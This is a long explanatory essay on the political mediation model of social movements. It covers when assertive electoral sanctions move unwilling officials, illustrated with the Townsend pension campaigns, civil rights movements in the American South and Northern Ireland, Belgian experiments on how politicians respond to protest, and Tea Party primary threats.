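# Movement Strategy When Few Officials Are Willing to Act

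## What does the political mediation model tell movements to do?

The political mediation model is a theory in political sociology about when social movements change what governments do. Edwin Amenta, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, and various colleagues have developed it since the early 1990s, largely by studying the American campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s and 1940s. They hold that no tactic works everywhere, because what a movement gets from a petition, a march or an election campaign depends on who is in office and on what officials in the relevant agency want and are able to do.

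This matters most to a movement whose goal few officials share. A movement needs legislators to pass its law and administrators to carry it out. If they already agree with the movement, it has little to do beyond showing them that the public cares, but that may change nothing if they disagree. The movement can then wait for friendlier officials, try to convert the current ones, or make them worse off if they refuse. Amenta's group favored the last option. Campaigners for stricter rules on advanced artificial intelligence face this choice today, much as the pension clubs did ninety years ago.

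### The terms

In their survey *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) define a political movement as people and organisations who lack power and try to change society through the state by drawing ordinary citizens into sustained political action. The definition covers lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches and civil disobedience. It excludes groups like the Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have a secure place in politics. It also excludes public opinion, since a cause can be popular without anyone organising for it.

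Mobilisation is the number of committed people and organisations a movement can bring into action. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, note that movements in democracies rely more on recruiting participants than on raising money. Mobilisation is necessary for influence but does not guarantee it. Amenta and colleagues give the example of friends who manage to collect money for a pizza and so get one. A group that has organised for a law, however, still depends on legislators.

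The movement hopes to win a collective benefit, a gain that usually comes through policy and goes to a whole group whether or not its members took part. An old person who never attended a meeting draws the same state pension as the secretary of the local pension club. Amenta's group prefer this measure to the older one of "success", meaning that an organisation achieved its stated aims. The Townsend Plan, the largest of the pension organisations, demanded $200 a month for almost every citizen over 60 who was not working. Congress rejected that and passed the Social Security Act of 1935, under which old-age assistance averaged about $20 a month by 1939. The Townsend Plan failed in its own terms, but under the model it still won a collective benefit if old people ended up with more than they would have had without it.

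The largest collective benefits are changes to the rules of politics, such as winning the vote, because they strengthen every later campaign by the group that wins them. A new law with an agency to enforce it ranks second, because its benefits continue until someone makes the effort to end them. One-off symbolic gestures rank last. Most movements seek laws with enforcement agencies, and the model's advice on tactics is mainly about those.

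Political context means who governs, how capable and sympathetic the relevant agencies are, and how open the political system is to popular influence. Some parts of it, such as the electoral system, hardly change for decades, while the party in power can change in a single election. Here, an unfavourable context is one in which neither the governing officials nor the relevant agency supports the movement's goal.

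The tactics are either limited pressure or assertive action. Limited pressure, such as lobbying, letter-writing and symbolic protest, shows support for a cause but threatens no loss. Assertive action threatens or applies sanctions through politics. A sanction is a loss or gain that the movement can make more likely for an official, usually the loss of office. *What Drives Progressive Policy?* (Amenta and Elliott 2019) gives as examples of assertive action electioneering, running candidates, and ballot initiatives, in which citizens take a proposed law straight to the voters.

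Assertive action is not the same as disruption, and Amenta and his colleagues deliberately dropped the usual contrast between disruptive and well-behaved tactics. A movement can unseat a senator without breaking any rules, while blocking a road for a day may not make any official more likely to lose an election.

### Earlier work on open and closed systems

The idea that context shapes protest predates the political mediation model. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, traces its first explicit use to Peter Eisinger, who asked in 1973 why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Eisinger found that riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to citizens and partly closed. Open governments drew grievances into ordinary political channels, while closed ones repressed or discouraged dissent before it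 could erupt. In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He sorted the four states by how open they were to outside demands and how strong they were at carrying out policy. Movements turned to confrontation when the system was closed and worked within it when it was open. How much change they achieved depended on the state's capacity to carry out policy.

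Amenta's group kept the idea but found it too coarse. Within any one country the influence of movements has risen and fallen over time, which a fixed national label cannot explain, and a state's bureaucracy may be strong on one subject and weak on another. Amenta and Young also dispute Kitschelt's description of the American system as open. Its separate branches give a movement many places to seek action, but an opponent can stop a bill at each of them. Having so many vetoes favours the opponents, because they usually need only to keep what they have, while a movement usually needs something new.

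The theories also differ in what they set out to explain. Eisinger, and Kitschelt in part, asked which tactics movements tend to use in a given political context, while Amenta's group asked which tactics work. A movement shut out of ordinary politics may well turn to confrontation, as Kitschelt found, and gain nothing by it.

### The prescription

Amenta, Halfmann and Young (1999) state the rule concisely in *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, a study of the Townsend movement in California. They argue that mobilisation and limited protest will bring collective benefits in favourable circumstances, and that "more assertive action is required in specified less favorable circumstances". Eleven years later, Amenta and colleagues described those circumstances in more detail. If the government is supportive and the relevant agency's staff are professional and supportive, limited or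 symbolic protest is likely to be enough. Without a supportive government or an agency with authority over the matter, gains are harder to win and the movement has to be more assertive.

| | Agency capable and supportive | Agency weak or unsupportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Government supportive** | Limited pressure is likely to be enough | Limited pressure can be enough, with the government as partner |
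| **Government unsupportive** | Limited pressure can be enough, with the agency as partner | The movement needs assertive action |

The 2010 survey is explicit about the two extremes, in which everyone is supportive or no one is. The mixed cases follow from the formal version that Amenta and Elliott published in 2019, as a hypothesis about why some American states paid generous pensions:

`MOBILIZATION*(ASSERTIVE + DEMOCRATIC + ADMINISTRATIVE)*obstacles → PROGRESSIVE POLICY`

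The notation comes from qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. Capitals mean that a condition is present, and lower case means that it is absent. The asterisk stands for "and", the plus sign for "or", and the arrow for "is sufficient for". Progressive policy is state action that helps disadvantaged groups, usually at the expense of more powerful ones. The formula means that a well-mobilised movement facing no structural obstacles will get progressive policy if it takes assertive action, if the Democratic Party governs, or if the state has a strong agency.

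Multiplying out the bracket gives three separate routes:

- `MOBILIZATION*ASSERTIVE*obstacles`
- `MOBILIZATION*DEMOCRATIC*obstacles`
- `MOBILIZATION*ADMINISTRATIVE*obstacles`

Every combination requires mobilisation along with assertive action, a friendly government or a strong agency. Amenta and Elliott call a left party in power a "functional equivalent" of assertive action, and they treat a powerful agency the same way. If they are right, assertive action can also substitute for either one, which makes the model interesting to a movement with few friends in office. Where the government is hostile and the agency weak, the movement's only remaining option is to combine mobilisation with assertive action.

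In the fuzzy-set form of the method, each condition gets a score between 0 and 1; "and" takes the lowest score in a group and "or" takes the highest. Suppose a state scores 0.8 for mobilisation, 0.7 for assertive action, 0.1 for Democratic government, 0 for its agency and 0.9 for the absence of obstacles. The bracket scores 0.7, the highest value inside it. The whole expression takes the lowest of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which is also 0.7, so the state counts as one where the model predicts generous policy. Without assertive action, the whole expression would score 0.1.

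The 2019 formula is a stronger claim than the earlier wording, which called assertive action "required" in an unfavourable context. If it is required, a movement in that context will fail without it but may also fail with it. Under the 2019 formula, mobilisation and assertive action together should be enough to bring results when there are no obstacles. A movement deciding how to spend its money needs this second claim to be true, because the first would only tell it what not to rely on.

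The model's labels also have to be adapted for other movements. "Democratic" refers to a particular party in the New Deal years, so another movement would have to substitute whichever party leans its way. "Administrative" is harder to adapt. Amenta and Elliott scored it by whether a state's labour commissioners had long-standing authority to make rules, which is a measure of strength. They assumed sympathy because officials in a domestic agency generally try to fulfil its social mission. That was reasonable for pensions in the 1930s, but a strong agency whose mission is to promote the industry that a movement wants to restrain would score well on this measure and still not be an ally. The table above therefore includes support as well as capacity.

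Amenta and Elliott compare their formula with others. In one, a Democratic government and a strong agency produce progressive policy without a movement, again provided there are no obstacles. If that is right, limited pressure looks most effective where policy might have come anyway, and a movement can easily take credit for what friendly officials would have done unprompted. Another formula, based on work by the political sociologist Marco Giugni, is much less hopeful for outsiders. It leaves out assertive action and requires mobilisation, a sympathetic government and favourable public opinion together. On this view, movements amplify existing support but cannot make up for its absence.

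Research up to 2010 strongly supported the general idea that context matters. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 movements or movement organisations, and found that 50 of these had a positive effect on politics. In 47 of the 50, the size of the effect varied with something else, most often which party held power. But Giugni's formula predicts that as well. It differs from the prescription on whether assertive action works when the wrong party is in power. Amenta and colleagues acknowledged that scholars had often claimed that electoral action by movements was influential but had rarely shown it.

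### Two kinds of unfavourable context

The prescription of assertive action applies only when an unsympathetic party holds office, not when the political system shuts people out. Assertive action works on such a party because its members know they can lose the next election. The formula treats the party as one missing partner among three.

Structural obstacles are lasting barriers to popular influence. Their absence is a factor outside the bracket in the calculation above, so obstacles at full strength give that factor a score of 0 and reduce the whole expression to 0, whatever the movement does. Amenta and Elliott count two such barriers. The first is an underdemocratised state, in which many people cannot vote, assemble or choose between real alternatives. They put all eleven former Confederate states in this class for the 1930s and 1940s, because these states used poll taxes, literacy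 tests, whites-only primaries and violence to keep African Americans, and many poor whites, from the polls. The second is a patronage party system, in which leaders keep supporters by handing out jobs and favours individually. These leaders dislike programmes that pay everyone who qualifies, since they could have used the same money to buy loyalty, and they fill the agencies with party workers who may not be able to run such programmes.

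Tactics matter so little in these places because people who cannot vote cannot credibly threaten to vote an official out, and the threat is weak when most voters owe their jobs to the official's party. Amenta and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult for a group to influence policy where its democratic rights are greatly restricted. The sensible goal for such a group may be the right to vote, though the researchers expect that to be about as hard to win as any large reform.

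Many of the obstacles American movements face fall between the two kinds. Winner-take-all elections make it nearly hopeless to found a lasting party, and only some states have the ballot initiative. These limits leave movements fewer assertive tactics, though they do not block popular influence as disenfranchisement did. A movement that wants something from Congress is left mainly with supporting or punishing individual candidates.

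### What far-reaching national goals require

The prescription is at its least encouraging when the goal is large. For a national movement in the United States that wants extensive change, Amenta and colleagues list five conditions that it is likely to need all at once:

- a favourable partisan context;
- an issue that is already on the political agenda;
- a high level of organisation and mobilisation;
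- credible claims, addressed both to elites and to the general public;
- plausible assertive action, such as electoral campaigns that punish opponents and help friends.

The first and last items are in tension. Under the prescription, a movement uses assertive action because the partisan context is bad. Here it needs both assertive action and a good context, so the action no longer seems to substitute for the context.

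What a movement should do depends partly on the size of its goal. The same survey suggests that smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or improving an existing policy, require few conditions. The 2019 formula is closer to these cases than it first appears, because it concerns how generously each state paid under Old Age Assistance, an existing programme for which Washington matched the states' spending. Congress had taken the far-reaching step of creating the programme in 1935, after the landslides of 1932 and 1934 had put Franklin Roosevelt and a large Democratic majority in power. A state movement facing Republican legislators in 1937 was asking them for more from that programme. A movement that asks an unwilling national government to set up something new is in a harder position, and the formula offers no direct evidence about that case.

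The two statements can also both be true if they describe different moments. A movement might begin under hostile officials, use elections to replace some of them and frighten others, and so help create the partisan context that a major law requires. Assertive action would then take several election cycles to work, and a movement that judged it by the next vote in Congress would give up too soon. This reading fits the emphasis Amenta's group places on slow-moving processes, but it is an inference from their work rather than a rule they state.

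Movements may have difficulty influencing some issues in any context. The survey lists military matters, issues tied to a country's deepest political divisions, issues on which public opinion is already very strong, and issues where large political or material stakes draw powerful opponents. Neither the table nor the formula accounts for these differences.

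## How can a threatened sanction move an unwilling official?

Assertive action is meant to change what officials do without first changing what they believe. A senator who dislikes a bill may still vote for it if she would probably lose her seat by voting against it. A movement has to take four steps to bring this about.

1. It finds something the official values. For most politicians this is office, but Amenta and colleagues also mention the electoral coalition an official is trying to build, standing in public opinion and, for administrators, support for their agency's mission.
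2. It shows that it can affect this thing. Organised members in the official's district are good evidence, and so is a colleague whom the movement has already beaten.
3. It ties the threat to a specific decision, such as a vote on a named bill, so that the official knows how to avoid the loss.
4. It lifts the threat if the official complies. A legislator who expects the movement to campaign against him whatever he does gains nothing by giving way.

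A promise of help works in the same way, provided the movement withholds it from officials who refuse.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, purely to illustrate how the parts fit together. Suppose that an official does what the movement wants when

`v + p·s > c`

Here v is how much the official likes the policy, and s is the loss the movement can inflict if the official refuses. p is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the official assigns to the movement inflicting that loss. c is the loss that opponents can inflict on an official who agrees.

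Let c = 10, s = 30 and p = 0.2. The threat then adds 0.2 × 30 = 6. A sympathetic official with v = 8 would not act without the threat, because 8 is less than 10, but would act with it, because 8 + 6 = 14. An unsympathetic official with v = 1 reaches only 7 and still refuses.

The same threat moved only the official who already nearly agreed. A modest sanction therefore produces amplification, the pattern in which movements succeed mainly where they already have friends. Substitution is also possible, but it takes a much bigger threat. To move the second official, p·s has to exceed 9. The movement could raise p above 0.3 by making the threat more believable, or raise s above 45 by threatening a more harmful sanction. It could instead persuade the official until v exceeds 4, or weaken the opponents until c falls below 7.

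Opponents can respond with threats of their own. If they raise c from 10 to 15, the movement loses even the sympathetic official, whose total is still 14. The movement now needs p above 0.23 to win back that official and above 0.46 to win the unsympathetic one. Once c reaches 31, the unsympathetic official refuses even when certain of punishment.

The fourth step also affects the arithmetic. Suppose officials see a 0.15 chance that the movement will attack them even if they comply. Refusing then raises the risk only from 0.15 to 0.2, so the threat is worth 1.5 instead of 6. The sympathetic official is back at 9.5 and refuses.

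### The cost of conceding and the cost of holding out

The political scientist Joseph Luders developed a similar account from the history of the American civil rights movement. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders 2010) compares two costs to a movement's target. The concession cost, roughly c, is what the target expects to lose by giving the movement what it wants. The disruption cost, roughly p·s, is what the movement makes the target lose, directly or through others, while the target holds out.

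Luders's term "disruption cost" covers more than disruptive action, because it includes lost votes as well as blocked streets. In *Federal Responses to Civil Rights Mobilization*, he criticizes research on the civil rights laws of the 1960s for concentrating on protests and dramatic violence and seldom giving enough weight to conventional political leverage.

Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders predicts:

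| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding out costs little** | The target follows local custom | The target resists |
| **Holding out costs a lot** | The target gives way | The target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The distinction makes public hostility less decisive than it looks. Most white southerners preferred segregation, but Luders argues that relatively few gained much from it, so most would have lost little by conceding. Outside strongholds in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, organised resistance to the civil rights movement was often weak. An estimate of c based on opinion alone would therefore have been too high.

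Turner and De Fazio applied the scheme to events in Northern Ireland in 1968. The civil rights movement wanted fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying local property taxes. On 5 October, police baton-charged marchers in Derry in front of television cameras. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, then threatened to cut off money to the unionist government in Belfast and to impose universal suffrage from London. The Belfast government also feared that granting universal suffrage could lose it loyalist supporters and set off loyalist violence.

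The cabinet stood to lose a lot whether it refused or agreed, and it wavered as predicted. It banned marches in Derry, and on 22 November it announced a plan that dealt with housing allocation and abolished the extra votes of companies but left out universal suffrage. The plan also split the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while student radicals prepared another march. A movement that makes it harder for officials to refuse, without making it easier for them to agree, may get an offer like this one. Wilson, rather than the marchers, held the strongest sanction, and he threatened to use it because they had made life awkward enough for London.

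William Craig, the minister responsible for the police, was an exception. He opposed the movement throughout, lost his post for doing so, and went on opposing it for decades. Turner and De Fazio attribute this to ideology and emotion, and criticise Luders for assuming that targets calculate what they stand to lose. They concede that Craig may have been calculating too, since his stand made him a leader of the loyalists outside the government. If ideology and emotion drove him, his v was so far below zero that no loss the movement could arrange would have outweighed it. If he was calculating, dismissal was a smaller loss to him than it seemed.

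### Assertive action, disruption and persuasion

Amenta and colleagues borrow a distinction between protest for threat, in which people refuse to comply with political or other institutions, and protest for persuasion, such as a large peaceful march intended to win over bystanders. Persuasion raises v, or lowers c by making the policy more popular. Threatening protest adds to p·s, but only to the extent that it hurts the official. A strike that shuts a port may do so. A blocked road may not hurt the relevant minister at all, and may even raise c if the public blames the protesters.

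Amenta and colleagues argue that politicians fear a movement that could drive them out of office much more than one that threatens to occupy their offices. They reason that politicians want both to be re-elected and to act on their party's principles and their own values. A sit-in interrupts this work until the police clear the room, but losing an election ends it. In their review, they present this as a judgement about politicians' motives and cite no direct measurement of what politicians fear.

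Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist, gives disruption far more credit. A joint review of her work and Amenta's, *When Movements Matter* (2007), summarizes her view that disruptive protest lay directly or indirectly behind the main surges of egalitarian reform in American history. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because in the theory she developed with Richard Cloward, disruption by poor people brings more public spending during electoral instability, when politicians are already anxious about votes.

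Protesters usually hope for a quick reaction, while an electoral threat is weaker when the next election is far off. A senator who has just won a six-year term can reasonably expect that by the time she runs again, many voters will have forgotten how she voted this winter.

### Experiments on how officials respond to protest

Researchers can rarely observe what goes on in a politician's mind during a protest, but two experiments with Belgian politicians have come close. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, studied 269 national and regional politicians in the spring of 2015, among them party leaders and ministers. Interviewers visited them in their offices and showed each of them two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a faster and more humane asylum procedure. The marchers' central demand was the same every time, but the researchers varied four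 features of the march at random:

- **numbers**: about 500 people, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected;
- **unity**: a single message, or a mixture that included peace in Syria;
- **worthiness**: calm behaviour, or broken windows and arrests;
- **commitment**: no further plans, or a follow-up march already on the calendar.

After each clip, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it, for instance by asking a question in parliament. Big crowds and a united message each raised all three ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. Calm behaviour raised agreement by about 0.4 points but had no clear effect on interest or intended action, and commitment had little effect on any of the ratings. Agreement averaged 6.4 for a march that scored high on every feature and 5.3 for one that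 scored low on every feature. For intended action, the averages were 5.3 and 4.2.

The politicians' existing views mattered far more than the march. In the researchers' model, the politician best disposed to asylum seekers has an agreement score of 8.6, and the one worst disposed has a score of 2.4. An ideal march would close about one point of that six-point gap.

Wouters and Walgrave also ran 48 tests of whether sympathetic politicians reacted more strongly than hostile ones. They found no significant difference, though a sample of this size could miss small ones. This suggests that hostile officials notice protest too, which is good news for a movement with few friends. Still, the same amount of pressure changes the decision of an official who was nearly willing, like the one with v = 8, but is not enough to change the other's.

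The experiment tested persuasion much more than threat. Most of the marchers in the clips looked foreign and poor, and Wouters and Walgrave say that the marchers' threat to politicians was not very credible. The experiment also measured politicians' intentions within minutes of a news clip, on one issue in one country, and politicians do not always do what they say they will.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* tracked 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue later received in parliament, government and legislation. Getting attention for an issue is still far from winning a favourable vote on it.

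In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) looked more directly at electoral motives. She asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest in their own municipality about the shortage of affordable housing. The protest had either 10 or 500 participants. Either they chanted peacefully, or some of them squatted in an empty house and disturbed the neighbours. Their demand was either concrete (turn a vacant office into housing) or vague (solve the housing crisis).

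Peaceful protest made politicians more willing to listen, to meet the protesters and to raise the issue within their party. A larger crowd made them more willing to discuss the issue with party colleagues and to send the police, but not clearly more willing to listen or meet. A concrete demand did not help, which is slight evidence against the advice to tie pressure to a specific decision. But the vague demand was also about housing, so politicians may have guessed what the protesters wanted, and neither version included a threat.

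Leuschner then asked the politicians what share of the protesters they thought were their own voters. The average guess was 29 percent, and peaceful conduct raised it more than the protest's size or the wording of its demand did. Left-wing politicians were as willing to listen to squatters as to peaceful marchers. Leuschner tentatively suggests this is because they see squatters as people who might vote for them. If she is right, an official facing a crowd pays close attention to whose voters are in it.

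### Endorsements, elections and ballot initiatives

An endorsement is the mildest electoral sanction. The movement publicly backs candidates with good voting records or firm promises, and the threat is that it will withdraw that support. Endorsements take few resources, and a movement can give them to politicians of either party. American movements have often avoided tying themselves to one party, partly to avoid driving away members who support the other. An endorsement gives a movement little leverage over a politician who is certain to win without it or who expects to get it regardless.

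Opposing an official in a general election threatens a bigger loss, but only where the seat is competitive. The movement also needs supporters who might switch sides or who would otherwise not vote. If its supporters would vote for the other party anyway, the official already expects to lose their votes and has no new reason to act.

A ballot initiative lets a movement pass a law without the official's agreement. Amenta and Elliott report that in Colorado in 1936, the National Annuity League put a minimum pension of $45 a month for people over 60 to the voters and won. Even a failed initiative can push an issue up the agenda, and a legislature that expects an initiative to pass has a reason to negotiate a milder law first. There is no national ballot initiative, so a movement that wants a federal law has to pressure members of Congress, many of whom are more vulnerable in a primary than in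 a general election.

### Primary threats and the Tea Party

In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election. Where one party is dominant, its incumbents face little risk in the general election, so the voters who can remove them are mostly in their own party. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that arose in 2009 to oppose government spending and the Obama administration, used this vulnerability effectively.

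In May 2010 it helped end the career of Robert Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah who was seeking a fourth term. According to Pergram (2010), in *What's the Matter With Utah?*, some 3,500 party activists denied him even a place in the Republican primary. The following year, The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP candidates in the Tea Party crosshairs* described Orrin Hatch, Utah's other senator, as moving to the right and courting the grassroots, hoping to avoid a serious challenger. Most of the other big-name Republicans who had displeased the activists were doing the same.

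Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who sometimes worked with Democrats on climate and immigration, said in an Associated Press story (2010) that worry about a challenge from the base made politicians less likely to practice "solution politics". The pressure continued after the Republican victories of November 2010. In The Nation's *Tea Party Senate Primary Campaigns to Watch*, a national coordinator for the Tea Party Patriots said that activists were open to challenging their Republican incumbents virtually everywhere. A threat this broad keeps every incumbent nervous, but it gives them little assurance that one vote that pleases the activists will end it.

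Liberal voters could not have frightened Hatch this way, no matter how many marched. When an unsympathetic party governs, a movement's most usable threat often comes from supporters who vote in that party's primaries. A movement whose members nearly all belong to the opposition has to rely on competitive general elections instead. The Tea Party also had an easier task than many movements. The senators it threatened were already conservative and differed from it largely over compromise and tactics, so they were closer to the official with v = 8 than to the one with v = 1.

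Incumbents rarely lose primaries. Kamarck and Wallner (2018), in *Anticipating Trouble*, calculate that primary challengers defeated only 2.8 percent of the members of Congress who had sought re-election since 1970. With p at 0.028 and s at 30, a threat would add less than 1 in the worked example. Kamarck and Wallner argue that members fear primaries anyway and adapt to avoid them, which would itself keep defeats rare. A single defeat can also frighten several colleagues. The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, tried to unseat Senator Arlen Specter. Kamarck and Wallner quote its president at the time, Stephen Moore, as saying that beating Specter would serve notice to three other wayward Republicans that they would be next.

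Surveys of state legislators confirm that the fear is real and suggest that it is exaggerated. In a survey described by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 257 legislators considered a hypothetical change that would move their state's gas tax halfway to the level they preferred, and 23 percent said they would vote no. *Rejecting Compromise*, by Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, attributes such refusals to fear of punishment in primaries. Anderson and colleagues find that believing voters were very likely to punish compromise made legislators 21 percent less likely to vote for a given proposal. In face-to-face interviews, the legislators mostly named primary voters as the people they feared, ahead of general-election voters and donors.

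In a survey experiment that Anderson and colleagues report in *Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real*, most primary voters rewarded compromise, and legislators risked punishment from voters in their own party who opposed the particular deal. For a movement, this means that a fairly small group with strong views on one issue can be enough to make a threat believable. It also means that p depends partly on reputation, and a movement that challenges an official and loses badly may find officials harder to frighten next time.

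Fear of primaries can also work against a movement. The legislators in these surveys refused changes they wanted themselves. If the governing party's primary voters dislike a movement's policy, their anger is part of c.

None of this proves that a primary threat has changed a particular vote in Congress. Kamarck and Wallner relied on interviews and secondary sources. They agree with Robert Boatright, a leading scholar of congressional primaries, that nobody can measure conclusively whether incumbents change their behaviour to ward off challengers. Hatch was already conservative by almost any standard, and he might have moved further right even if Bennett had kept his seat.

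## Has assertive action worked under unsympathetic governments?

Surveys and interviews suggest that politicians fear electoral punishment, but they do not show that this fear produces policy. One way to test this is to compare places where a movement used assertive action with places where it did not. The pension campaigns of the 1930s allow this comparison because one national movement faced 48 state governments that ran the same programme but paid very different amounts. Studies of the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March instead use differences in weather, which made some local protests bigger than others more or less by chance.

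### The pension movement in 48 states

By early 1936 the Townsend Plan had about 1.5 million members in some 8,000 clubs, which held meetings, collected donations and intervened in elections. Most of the states that paid well at first were in the West, though Massachusetts and New Hampshire were also among the leaders. Amenta and Elliott set out to explain why some states paid more than others.

Rich states could afford higher pensions, so they compared each state's average payment with what its income per head and its share of elderly people would predict. By this standard, 17 states were more generous than not in 1936–38. The comparison used these conditions:

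- **mobilisation**: the number of Townsend clubs per congressional district, with 30 clubs as the halfway point between a weak and a strong movement;
- **assertive action**: the share of the state's members of Congress who won in 1936 with the Townsend Plan's endorsement, with 15 percent as the halfway point;
- **Democratic government**: whether Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature for a substantial part of the period;
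- **a strong agency**: labour commissioners with rule-making power;
- **public support**: answers to a 1938 Gallup poll that asked how much a single old person should receive each month;
- **structural obstacles**: restricted voting rights or patronage parties.

Each state gets one fuzzy-set score for how well it fits a combination of conditions, and another for how generous its pension was. Two figures then summarise how closely the scores match:

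`consistency = sum of the smaller score in each state ÷ sum of the combination scores`

`coverage = sum of the smaller score in each state ÷ sum of the generosity scores`

Suppose three states score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for a combination, and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 for generosity. The smaller of each state's two scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. The combination scores add up to 1.5, so consistency is 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. It is below 1 because the second state scores higher for the combination than for generosity. The generosity scores add up to 2, so coverage is 1.3 ÷ 2, or 0.65. Coverage is low mainly because the third state is generous but barely fits the combination, so something else must explain its generosity.

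High consistency means that states with the combination nearly always paid well, and high coverage means that the combination accounts for much of the generosity.

### Results for 1936–38

Amenta and Elliott found four combinations that led to generous pensions. All four also required the absence of structural obstacles.

| Combination | Consistency | Coverage | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agency, no assertive action | 0.935 | 0.350 | Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Nevada, New Hampshire |
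| Strong agency, Democratic government, low public support | 0.982 | 0.240 | Arizona, Idaho, Utah, Washington |
| No Democratic control, assertive action, public support | 0.850 | 0.173 | Maine, Minnesota, Oregon |
| No Democratic control, mobilisation, assertive action | 0.864 | 0.335 | California, Maine, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota, Wisconsin |

The last row is the most direct evidence for the prescription. In six states that Democrats did not control, a well-organised movement that helped elect its candidates coincided with generous pensions, and this combination accounts for about a third of the generosity in the country. The formal hypothesis predicted the same result under any government, but it appeared only where Democrats were not in control, the situation that matters most to a movement with few sympathetic officials.

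The first two rows fit the other side of the prescription. A state with a strong agency could become generous without assertive action from the movement, and by Amenta and Elliott's count, about half of the states they could explain became generous through officials and parties. The first row shows only that Arizona and Nevada paid well without assertive action, not that such action would have done harm there.

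Colorado is in the first row because the researchers measured assertive action by elections to Congress, which left out the initiative that gave Colorado its $45 pension. Amenta and Elliott themselves credit the initiative, so Colorado is evidence for assertive action even though it is listed in the table under strong agencies.

Kansas paid generous pensions although it had none of the conditions that should have produced them. Amenta and Elliott suggest that they may have missed a local movement there, since a group called the People's Annuity Plan was demanding $25 a week and three candidates for governor in 1938 called for higher pensions. They may be right, but someone looking for overlooked activity in a state that does not fit the theory will probably find some.

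At the other end, each of the ten stingiest states had restricted voting or patronage parties, and none had assertive action. They therefore provide no evidence of what assertive action would have achieved without those obstacles.

### Weaknesses in the early result

The measure of assertive action counts endorsed candidates who won. Voters who sent a Townsend candidate to Congress may already have wanted generous pensions, and the movement may have endorsed some candidates because they already agreed with it. The measure may therefore partly reflect sympathy that existed before anyone applied pressure. The poll was supposed to capture public sympathy separately, but it had only about 3,000 respondents across 48 states, or roughly 60 per state, too few to measure it well in each state.

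Members of Congress also did not set their state's pension. If their victories raised it, the most likely reason is that state politicians noticed what the movement could do in an election and adjusted, as the account of sanctions would predict. The comparison includes no direct evidence of that step.

"No Democratic control" is also a rough proxy for an unsympathetic government, because it covers states under Republicans, states where the parties shared power and states where a third party governed. Wisconsin's governor from 1935 to early 1939, for example, was Philip La Follette of the Progressive Party, which stood to the left of many Democrats. The combination also omits the agency, so it does not isolate the fully unfavourable contexts the prescription is about.

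The number of cases is small for the number of conditions. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there were only 48 states. Amenta and Elliott accepted a combination as real even if only one state had it. Twelve detailed combinations met their standard for generosity, but these covered only 14 states, so at least ten of the twelve rested on a single state. The four routes in the table simplify those twelve combinations.

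The influence may also have run from pensions to the movement. Ternullo, in *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, used the uneven expansion of old-age assistance between 1932 and 1940 and found that more generous payments raised turnout in counties with many elderly people. A state that paid generous pensions for reasons unrelated to the movement could therefore have ended up with more politically active pensioners. This is less of a problem for the 1936 elections, which came early in the period, than for the movement's later activity.

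Amenta and Elliott warn that pensioners were a sympathetic group, which limits how far the findings apply to other causes. Most voters had ageing parents or expected to grow old themselves, and they could easily picture what a pension would do for them. A politician who gave way to the Townsend clubs risked little anger from anyone except taxpayers and business, so c in the worked example was probably low.

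### Results for 1947–49

When Amenta and Elliott repeated the analysis for 1947–49, assertive action no longer substituted for a friendly government. Eleven of the 17 states that had been generous at the start were still generous. Three of the four new combinations described states of this kind, and all three included mobilisation. A movement that had won a good pension could apparently keep it by staying organised, while pensions without such backing could lose value as prices rose.

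A state that had not been generous before had only one route, which combined mobilisation, assertive action, public support and a Democratic government. Only Oklahoma fitted, and the combination's consistency was just 0.673. On this evidence, assertive action worked alongside sympathetic officials and did not replace them.

The public-support scores in this analysis still came from the 1938 poll. When Amenta and Elliott left them out, coverage rose from 51 to 59 percent and a movement route to generous pensions remained. The later result is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that movements matter than Oklahoma's isolated position suggests, but it adds no support for the claim that they can do without allies.

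In 1938, organisations in eight states besides Colorado and California pressed for pension initiatives, but that year's elections brought defeats. Republicans then regained most northern legislatures, the Second World War pushed pensions off the national agenda, and further state initiatives also failed. These failures came while the movement was concentrating on the states and using one of the most assertive tactics available, under the kind of government for which the model recommends it.

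Part of the contrast between the two periods comes from a change in how assertive action was measured. For the 1930s, Amenta and Elliott counted only candidates who won. For the 1940s, they counted any state with a pension initiative, whether or not it passed. The later measure is closer to the choice a movement faces when planning a campaign, because the movement can decide to make an attempt but can't guarantee that it will succeed.

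### Two other pension studies

*The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, a 1999 study of California, looked more closely at one of the six states in the key combination. It combined a history of the Townsend movement with statistical analysis and a "similar systems" comparison, which compares cases that are alike in most respects to isolate what differed. The movement affected California's pensions, and its influence varied with the political context in a way consistent with the model. The detailed history makes it more plausible that pressure from the movement influenced California's pensions, but the study does not add a new case to the six.

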